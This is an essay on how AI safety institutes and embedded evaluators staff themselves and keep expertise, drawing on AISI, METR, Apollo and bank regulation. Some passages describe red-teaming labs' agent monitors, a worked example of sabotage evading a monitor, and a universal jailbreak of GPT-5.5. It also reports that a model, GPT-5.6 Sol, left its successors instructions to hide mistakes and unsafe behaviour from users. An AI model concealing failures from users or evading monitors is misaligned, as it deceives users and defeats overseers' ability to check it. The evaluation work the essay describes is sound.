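In June 2023, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the task force that became AISI, the department responsible for it had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. The institute had over 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025.

Several of the institute's first senior staff had worked in labs, including Jade Leung, Irving, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had been at DeepMind. Hiring senior people first gave younger researchers someone to learn from, which matters to anyone choosing between the institute and a lab.

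The institute could not compete on pay. In 2025 it mostly advertised salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs in London with salaries starting above £200,000, not including shares.

So people who took these jobs must have wanted something else. In his post on joining, Irving wrote that every part of AI safety was short of staff, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked a lot of people whether he should go, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He also got to decide what to work on. When he asked what he would do if others were already running the evaluations, someone at the institute asked for his ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. Hong's research on outside hires suggests that this kind of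 authority makes a recruit much more valuable.

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. It had also built Inspect and worked extensively on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving started a safety case team soon after he arrived, and it later split into several because the work varies with how well people understand a risk.

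Irving (2026) writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when developers agree on a danger and have defences against it, such as people seeking help with biological weapons, the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. Loss of control is harder because people disagree about whether and how it could happen. When AISI began to study *AI control*, meaning ways to limit the harm from a model that works against its developers, no developer had such defences, so one team had to simulate them for another to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this, but AISI had already practised attacking such defences by then.

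Some of the institute's staff have gone to labs. Tomek Korbak was at AISI when he co-wrote a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning with Mikita Balesni, who was then at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI and were among the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. There seems to be no public count of how many others have left AISI or where they went. If technical staff stay for three years on average, an institute with 100 of them needs to hire about 33 a year to stay the same size.

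### Irving's change of mind

Irving left DeepMind thinking he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, which had the frontier models and computing power. After two years in government, he called this "a bad take".

Irving still thinks some research is easiest to do in a lab, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he now thinks he was wrong to treat this research as the important part. Lab researchers naturally do what their lab makes easy, and Irving thinks that this, along with cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink", keeps the labs' safety efforts within a fairly narrow range of strategies. He isn't confident that those strategies will be enough, and thinks independent organisations might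 find ones that work.

Irving's account is better evidence for the worry about like-minded colleagues than most of what critics offer, because he describes a belief that he held and recognised as a product of his surroundings only after he had left. But it is one person's account, and he wrote it while preparing to start an independent research organisation and trying to recruit his own successor, so he had reasons to think well of research outside the labs.

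His own job also changed. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases and the rest on topics from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. Within days of arriving, he was asked to check the technical wording of commitments that companies would sign at the AI summit in Seoul. Researchers who stayed in a lab would rarely get such a task, and someone without lab experience might have struggled to do it well.

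Irving left AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and co-founded the non-profit Resolution. He wrote that AISI was his favourite job so far and that he would continue to advise it. Higher pay or more freedom might not have kept him, because he wanted to live elsewhere. Any institute far from California will probably lose some of its best people for the same reason.

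### Washington and Brussels

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the government's standards agency. In April 2024 it also recruited a very experienced researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety. He had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

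The American institute has been less stable than the British one. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, which was alarming because they made up nearly all of the institute's staff. In June, the Trump administration changed the institute's name and purpose. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) mentioned in April that Chris Fall would reportedly be the new director. Experienced evaluators can learn a new director's priorities, but it is harder to recruit people from labs to an institute that may soon change again.

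In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had over 125 staff. That count includes lawyers, policy officials and people who work on encouraging the use of AI, so it isn't directly comparable to AISI's similar headcount. The EU generally hires only citizens of its member states, which rules out many people at labs in California and London.

The AI Office has legal powers that its British counterpart lacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. In 2025 it also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks. The Commission can therefore hire outsiders for some of the know-how it lacks, but it still needs staff who know what to demand and can tell a good evaluation from a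 bad one.

Reliable recent counts of technical staff and leavers are hard to find for CAISI and the AI Office. Britain's experience may not apply to other governments that try to build such a team.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Placing evaluators inside a lab lets an outside body see the lab's current work without having to match the lab's salaries. METR had tried this on a small scale before. According to the publications list on METR's website, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

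The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is much broader. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report, says the six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

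Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories the two agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. These terms took some negotiating. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

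Only METR has this degree of access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

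Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must meet:

- enough expertise to assess a model's abilities and notice when a test is failing, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned
- financial and operational independence from the company
- access that extends beyond the model to how the company trained it and how its safeguards work
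- freedom to publish

The first two conditions can conflict. People who have worked at a lab are the most likely to notice a failing test, but many of them own shares in the lab, and Clubic reports that the independence rule excludes shareholders. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so an evaluator that recruits from labs may be unable to send a recruit back to the company they know best.

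METR now has more trouble with scale than with money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces. Krell's company sells security services, so he may have a commercial interest in more auditing, but it is hard to disagree with him about the number of people.

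An evaluator can't acquire know-how from a lab that doesn't have it, and METR has already met this problem at OpenAI. Two of its staff worked with Greenblatt on the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More staff and more time would have helped, but he also said that nobody had good ways of understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

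### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The table lists the four placements alongside METR's at Anthropic.

| Lab | Assessor | People and time | What the assessor examines |
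|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
| OpenAI | METR | At first, one very large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
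| OpenAI | Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Models' inner workings during training |

OpenAI lets the assessors see some of what its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved partway through training). Checkpoints matter because an evaluator who gets only the finished model may miss what went wrong earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

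Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. This concern is plausible, since UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving later versions of itself instructions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will be able to study the relevant code, data, rewards and written reasoning, and to question intermediate checkpoints.

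OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not just because the information would make OpenAI look bad. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

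This rule addresses a real problem, because an offhand remark from one engineer is weak evidence about a company. But Apollo's staff can still learn where to look next from a remark they can't publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

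Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because outsiders most need someone else to examine the models they can't use themselves. Transluce will give a complete version of its findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce will also report which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

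Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes the extra help.

### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall short of that standard. Transluce, one of the assessors, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

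Critics have focused on the limits on assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him, but his description of the terms matches what the assessors have published.

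Mother Jones makes the broader complaint that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation decides much of its scope. It points out that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Altman and five other technology executives signed with President Trump in September. Mowshowitz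 thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and a pilot is a reasonable way to begin. But Anthropic had accepted broader terms a month earlier, so it is harder to argue that nobody knew how to do more. The next round should be more informative, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

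*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A placement of six weeks or four months is well short of that. It may also be too short for learning, since a visitor can easily spend the first few weeks finding out where a company keeps things.

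### Judging a lab's work and doing it

Whether limited access is enough depends on what an outside body needs to know. Researchers training a safer model have to choose data, design rewards, keep a huge computing job running and repair it when it fails, while those judging someone else's model have to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about it. These skills overlap, but the phrase "lab know-how" makes them sound more alike than they are.

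Suppose a lab says its monitor catches 95% of attempts by AI agents to sabotage the lab's work. An evaluator finds that the monitor covers only 80% of what the agents do. If attempts are spread evenly, the lab would catch $0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\%$ of them. The evaluator then designs cleverer attempts, and the monitor catches only half of those it sees, so the figure falls to $0.50 \times 0.80 = 40\%$. The evaluator has to think to ask what the monitor covers and be good at inventing attacks, but doesn't need to know how to build the monitor or train the agents.

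Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than an outsider feasibly could, but argues that detecting scheming probably takes different expertise from developing models. Since this expertise does little to make a company's product more competitive, no single lab has much reason to develop a lot of it. An outside evaluator could gather it in one place and use it at several labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outsiders with specialised expertise and a fresh view. This division of labour is plausible, although both organisations have an interest in it, since Apollo sells itself as an evaluator and the labs would rather keep the larger role.

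Collins, who had studied the laser builders, later argued that people can judge a practice they can't perform if they have *interactional expertise*, a fluency in the field's language that comes from long contact with the people who do the work. He had spent decades among gravitational wave physicists. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins's.

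That result is encouraging for evaluators who have never trained a frontier model. It also shows how long it takes to become fluent, and that people did so by spending time with practitioners. A list of approved employees restricts that contact. Evaluators also have to find mistakes, and being able to talk like a physicist doesn't mean someone can find a physicist's mistake.

The distinction is weakest for questions about training. People who have never trained a large model can be very good at breaking a chatbot's safeguards, which takes persistence and ingenuity. But Apollo's first task is to decide whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to undermine their safeguards, and that requires looking at a reward and foreseeing how a model might exploit it. Researchers usually learn to do this by training models and seeing them exploit rewards, as Huang and colleagues did with their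 unreadable summaries. An evaluation team taking on such questions probably needs at least one person with that experience.

Evaluators' skill is also of little use without access to the model at the right time. In April 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer complained that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. AISI already had the know-how, and hiring more people from labs would not have helped.

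### What the outside body keeps

A safety institute can use a recruit's general skill while the recruit stays, but Singh and Agrawal's data on inventors suggest that much of it may leave with the recruit. AISI has tried to turn individual skill into something more durable, such as Inspect, published methods and teams that other people now lead. Irving also promised to keep advising AISI. Only their later work can show whether the teams he started are as good without him.

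Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date. Irving left DeepMind at the end of 2023, and much of what he knew about its systems was surely outdated by 2026, though his experience of how promising safety methods fail would have stayed useful for longer. An institute that hires for judgement can probably wait years between recruits from any one lab, but one that wants to know how labs train models now would need a new recruit every year or so.

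The six METR people placed at Anthropic see current work, but they work apart from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to what the team does. So the six learn a great deal, but in the short run METR as an organisation may learn little more than the public does.

The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, and it is hard to see how the company could have agreed without it, since METR also has a placement at OpenAI. But it also limits outside evaluators' ability to carry expertise from one lab to another, which is the best argument for having them. If someone at Anthropic shows METR an effective way to search millions of transcripts for misbehaviour, METR's team at OpenAI could use it the following week. Courts have some experience deciding whether such knowledge is a trade secret or a general skill when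 an employee changes labs. For an evaluator, the answer depends largely on the contract, and a cautious organisation that could lose a lab's goodwill may well choose to say nothing.

Some skill seems to carry over from one placement to another. In October METR published the results of a second three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found new vulnerabilities, as happened in the earlier exercise at Anthropic. The pair may already have been good at this, but METR was at least able to repeat the same kind of test at a competitor, which is a good sign for its evaluation skills. There is no similar sign that METR has become better at training models, and it has little chance to under its agreements.

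An embedded evaluator can also end up joining the lab. A lab that has watched an evaluator work in its offices for four months has had an unusually long time to assess a possible recruit, and it can offer higher pay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally makes someone wait before taking a job with the other party. It would protect the evaluator's independence, but like a non-compete clause, it would also delay the spread of what the person had learned.

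A lab can also buy an evaluator's whole organization instead of recruiting individuals. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own.

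## How to staff a new safety institution

The founder of a new safety institution with 40 technical posts should decide what work it will do before deciding whom to hire, because each way of staffing it suits different work. People who think researchers carry know-how with them would spend the money on senior staff from the leading labs. Those who think newcomers can learn it from papers and software would train them on public tools. Those who think researchers depend on colleagues and equipment would hire whole teams and give them a computing cluster. Critics of the labs would avoid hiring from them.

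A new institution's budget limits which staffing plans are possible. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), America's CAISI, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Spread over 40 posts, that is $250,000 each to cover salaries, computing, offices and everything else. It would pay for very few senior people from labs and no large computing cluster.

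A new safety institution doesn't need to hire staff for every task. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues describe four ways to develop an evaluation: a government can do it alone, work with contractors, give grants to outside organisations, or leave it to the AI companies. A founder could, for example, pay a biosecurity organisation to write a test of weapons knowledge and employ only enough biologists to judge the results.

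### Four ways to fill 40 posts

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how different the plans would look.

| Plan | Possible staff | Work it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lab alumni | 15 alumni, 25 junior researchers | Judging how a lab trained a model and whether its safety case holds up | High pay, conflicts of interest, shared blind spots |
| Public tools and trained newcomers | 5 experienced evaluators, 35 newcomers | Testing finished models | Staff may miss faults that arose in training |
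| Whole teams with their own computing power | 4 teams of 8, 8 engineers to run the cluster | Training models with planted flaws, trying out safety methods | Cost of the cluster, and a team can leave together |
| Recruits from outside the leading labs | 30 specialists, 10 software engineers | Biological and cyber risks, statistics, research the labs neglect | Slow start on questions about lab systems |

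Newcomers can contribute soonest by testing finished models. A good programmer can learn the Inspect evaluation framework, run published tests and try to get past a model's safeguards without having trained a model. Newcomers need a few experienced evaluators to teach them which results to distrust, but hiring them for this work is the cheapest plan and probably the quickest to start.

Lab alumni are worth their higher pay when an institution is investigating how a model was trained, such as whether a reward encouraged it to hide its mistakes. An institution may not need many of them. Beth Barnes, who had spent three years at OpenAI, founded METR alone in 2022, and it had 20 employees two years later, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her experience at OpenAI surely helped, but we can't tell how much from METR's growth.

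The type of experience matters too. *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries*, a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, examined 1,833 arrivals of inventors at 174 companies in the American laser industry. Recruits added considerably more to a company's knowledge when their background matched what it was developing. In an experiment for the same dissertation, groups of three built ships in a simple production task, and a randomly chosen member then moved to another group, bringing a better method. Groups did better when the newcomer had worked on every part of the ship rather than one step on an assembly line. By analogy, a researcher who has taken evaluations from first idea to final report may pass on more than one who handled a single stage at a large lab, though a short task in groups of three is weak evidence about research careers.

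The dissertation also includes interviews with 19 laser scientists and engineers. Those who had moved for a better opportunity used their earlier experience more than those who had left to escape a bad job. A safety institution will attract some people who are mainly unhappy with their lab, so its interviewers should ask candidates what they want to build as well as why they are leaving.

Hiring whole teams makes the most sense if the institution will train models itself. Star analysts who moved with colleagues maintained their performance better than those who moved alone, but a team that trains models also needs computing power and people to keep the cluster running. Recruits from outside the labs suit work that depends on another profession, such as computer security, or on ideas that lab staff tend to overlook.

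An institution that mostly tests other people's models might reasonably start with 6 former AI lab employees, 18 engineers trained on public tools, 10 specialists from other fields, and a team of 6 that trains small models with planted flaws. This split is a judgement. An institution that wanted to develop new safety methods should give the model-training team many more posts and a much larger computing budget.

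None of these plans would let 40 people watch every lab continuously, since dividing them among five labs would give each lab eight. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, reports having more than 3,000 full-time examiners. The institute also says that the largest banks each have hundreds of examiners, but it calls that evidence anecdotal and has an interest in lighter supervision.

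### What happens when experts leave

Assume that a quarter of the staff leave each year. An expert then has a $0.75^2 = 0.56$ chance of still being there after two years. If there are $n$ experts in the same skill and each decides independently, the chance that at least one remains is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - 0.75^2)^n$$

which is 0.81 for two experts and 0.92 for three.

But colleagues often leave together. A lab may recruit several at once, a popular leader may take friends along, or a government may change the institution's purpose. To see how much this matters, assume a one-in-ten chance each year that everyone with a particular skill leaves at once, and keep each person's total chance of leaving at 25%. Then

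$$P_n = 0.9^2\left[1 - \left(1 - (0.75/0.9)^2\right)^n\right]$$

where $0.9^2$ is the chance of avoiding a joint departure for two years, and $0.75/0.9$ is each person's chance of staying through a year without one.

| Experts in the skill | At least one left after two years, if they decide independently | The same, with a one-in-ten yearly chance that all leave together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
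| 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Two unconnected experts are slightly safer than three who may leave together. Adding more people from the same group cannot raise the figure above 0.81. If colleagues always left together, it would stay at 0.56 however many there were. A founder who hires an intact team for its shared skill should therefore find someone outside the team who can do its most important work.

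The assumed rate may be too high. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who entered American bank regulation in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, but only 64% of those who entered in 2008. These figures imply losses of about 4% and 14% a year. They count only people who left regulation altogether, so turnover at any one agency was probably higher. The most educated regulators tended to leave sooner for the private sector, which is a bad sign for an institution staffed by AI researchers.

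Even with spare experts, an institution is likely to lose at least one skill. If it relies on eight separate skills and has two independent experts in each, it has only about an 18% chance of keeping all eight for two years without new recruits, at the assumed departure rate. Three experts in each would raise the chance to about 50%, but would take up 24 of the 40 posts. Having one person cover several skills saves posts, but a single departure then weakens several areas at once.

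Senior managers also need deputies who can take over if they leave. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. A capable deputy can keep the work going after one resignation, but can't do much about political instability.

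### The price of keeping know-how

Training a second expert may be cheaper than hiring one. The Carnegie Mellon dissertation cites research by Agrawal (2006) on attempts to transfer technical knowledge from academic inventions. These attempts succeeded 13% of the time when the inventor was not directly involved and 84% of the time when the inventor gave more than 1,000 hours of help. Inventors may have spent the most time on projects that were already going well, so their help probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, 1,000 hours is more than half a working year, so if six lab alumni each spent that long teaching, the institution would give up over three working years from its most expensive staff.

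The institution should pair each recruit with a teacher on real evaluations from the recruit's first weeks. If it waits a year for the recruit to settle in, then at the assumed departure rate, a quarter of the teachers will have left.

Written records take less of the experts' time than pairing but, like the laser builders' articles, can only supplement it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose at least a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. An institution's internal record should also include what failed: the settings staff tried and dropped, the results that looked wrong, and why they gave up on an approach. If all 40 people spent two hours a week on this, it would take as much time as about two full-time posts.

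A *secondment* lends someone to another organisation for a few months. If two people leave for six months each, the institution loses a year of one person's work, and the host may try to hire them. A placement at a university or another evaluator creates fewer conflicts of interest than one inside a frontier lab, but staff learn less about how labs train models now.

Fixed terms can attract people who would not resign from a lab or a university but would take two years' leave. Everyone also knows from the start how long they have to pass on what they know. But if all 40 posts had two-year terms, the institution would need 20 recruits a year, twice as many as at the assumed turnover rate. Someone who plans to return to a lab may also hesitate to criticise it. A few such posts, with end dates spread over the year, would probably be enough.

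Keeping in touch with former staff takes very little effort. Irving, for example, still advises AISI. The institution should limit what it tells those who have joined a lab. They can explain why they designed an old test in a certain way, but they should not see new hidden test questions or unpublished findings about their employer or its rivals.

### What bank regulators have learned

Planned returns and secondments raise an old worry about the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they supervise. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) describes two views of it. One is that the prospect of a job at a bank biases regulators' decisions in the banks' favour. The other is that this prospect helps regulators attract able people who would otherwise never work for them. Sheila Bair, a former head of an American bank regulator,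 held the first view and, PBS reported, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people both joined and left regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs, we might expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits better with "regulatory schooling", in which people work for a regulator to gain skills that banks will later pay for. State-level data on staff movements can't rule out favours in individual cases, though. Schooling could also distort an evaluator's work, since staff might prefer complicated tests that make their own expertise more valuable.

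If the schooling view is right, a lifetime ban would remove one of the main reasons able people have to join. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers warn that limits on mobility could make it harder for regulators to attract and keep talented staff. The same is probably true of an institution that can't match the labs' pay.

Little direct evidence exists about secondments, and the nearest comes from examiners who work inside banks. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. The staff he interviewed said its culture was too deferential to the banks. Interviews can't show how much of this came from working inside the banks, but embedded evaluators face a similar temptation to stay on good terms with the people they work beside.

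Regulators try to limit the danger of capture by moving examiners between banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2019), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) moves the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years. The OCC also has other staff review examination findings before it sends its conclusions to the bank. The Federal Reserve has a similar five-year policy. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had no such rule for the case managers of large banks, so they could stay with one bank for many years.

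*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a study that found relatively few benefits from rotating company auditors, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a new audit partner took over. The new partners may have noticed mistakes that their predecessors had missed. But auditors learn more about a company the longer they work with it, and GovAI warns that new evaluators would have to learn each developer's systems from the beginning.

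A five-year limit would hardly affect a safety institution, because at the assumed turnover rate only 24% of its staff would still be there after five years. An institution with six people inside a lab might instead replace two of them every six months. Each person would then stay for eighteen months, and four of the six would always know the lab's systems.

### Shares, recusal and secrets

An institution can require alumni who own shares in a lab to sell them or to stay out of any evaluation of that company. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the second approach, known as recusal. Apollo also refuses work if its payment depends on the result. Selling may become easier for people who leave Anthropic, because the company has filed the paperwork required before listing its shares (Mowshowitz, October 2026).

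Recusal can leave an institution without a skill it needs. If its only two experts on training rewards both own Anthropic shares, neither can work on a question about Claude. So the experts in each critical skill should come from different labs where possible. If an institution hires two alumni each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, four can still work on questions about any one of those labs after the other two recuse themselves. GovAI thinks excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the relevant expertise.

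Rules about conflicts of interest work only if someone checks compliance. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC, a US bank regulator, had no policy of checking its data on possible conflicts when choosing a team to examine a bank. American audit firms must declare relevant relationships in writing before they accept an engagement, and again every year. A safety institution could keep a register of similar declarations from its staff and check it each time it assigns people to a lab.

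The founder also has to decide whether a donor's investments count as a conflict of interest. In September 2026 a Substack writer accused METR of such a conflict because some of its philanthropic support could be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without checking it. Moskovitz said he did not personally benefit from the shares, and METR does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations. Publishing a list of donors and their known stakes in labs would let readers judge the connection, though it would not end such arguments.

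A cooling-off period makes people who leave an oversight body wait before they join a company they oversaw. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar stepped down from the independent trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission to become the company's head of global affairs (Reuters, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions on the trust, but a waiting period would make it easier to believe that it didn't. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they recently examined.

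Making staff wait before they join a lab makes recruitment harder, as GovAI points out, unless the institution pays for the wait. At the assumed rate, 10 of the 40 staff leave each year. If four of them go to labs and each waits six months on full pay, the cost is two annual salaries, or 5% of the payroll. A cheaper safeguard is to have a colleague check the recent work of anyone who accepts a job at a lab. According to Mondaq's summary of GAO's *Bank Supervision*, the FDIC lacked a process for deciding when to check the work of examiners leaving for banks.

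Recruits also owe their former employers confidentiality, so the institution's records of failed work should cover only its own experiments. To learn how a lab trained a model, the institution should ask the lab under an access agreement or use any legal powers it has, rather than rely on a recruit's memory. Recruits who think their old lab has concealed a danger should be able to consult an independent lawyer about whistleblower protection before they tell their new colleagues.

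### Checking that colleagues have learned

The simplest test of whether a recruit has passed on their know-how is to have colleagues repeat one of the recruit's evaluations without the recruit. Two people could take the written record, run the evaluation on the same model and write their own conclusions. If they get similar scores, the record is good enough to follow. But they may only have run the same code, so they also need to show that they can interpret the results.

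A manager could test whether a new evaluator has learned from an experienced one by secretly breaking an evaluation. For example, a model might score zero on a hacking test because the software it needs won't start, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A well-trained evaluator should read the logs, notice the fault and refuse to report the score. Another good check is to have the new evaluator run the evaluation on an unfamiliar model, because the old settings may not suit it.

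The team that trains models with planted flaws could supply a harder test. Before a recruit arrives, the existing staff would look for the flaws in one set of models. A year later, the same people would examine a new set of similar difficulty without the recruit's help. The institution should keep the new flaws secret from the recruit, who might otherwise teach colleagues to find those particular ones. SecureBio similarly keeps some of its test questions private to check whether a model has merely learned the others.

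Testing staff on more models makes it easier to distinguish improvement from chance. If the staff found 3 flaws in 10 models before working with the recruit and 7 in 10 afterwards, a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. If they found 9 in 30 and then 21 in 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Staff might also have improved because of better software or another year's practice, so the institution should compare people who worked with the recruit with similar colleagues who did not.

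Another check is whether someone who learned from the recruit can teach a newcomer. Collins's middlemen, who had never built a laser, could not teach others to build one. If a newcomer who has never worked with the recruit can find planted flaws and spot a broken test, the institution will probably keep the skill after the recruit leaves.

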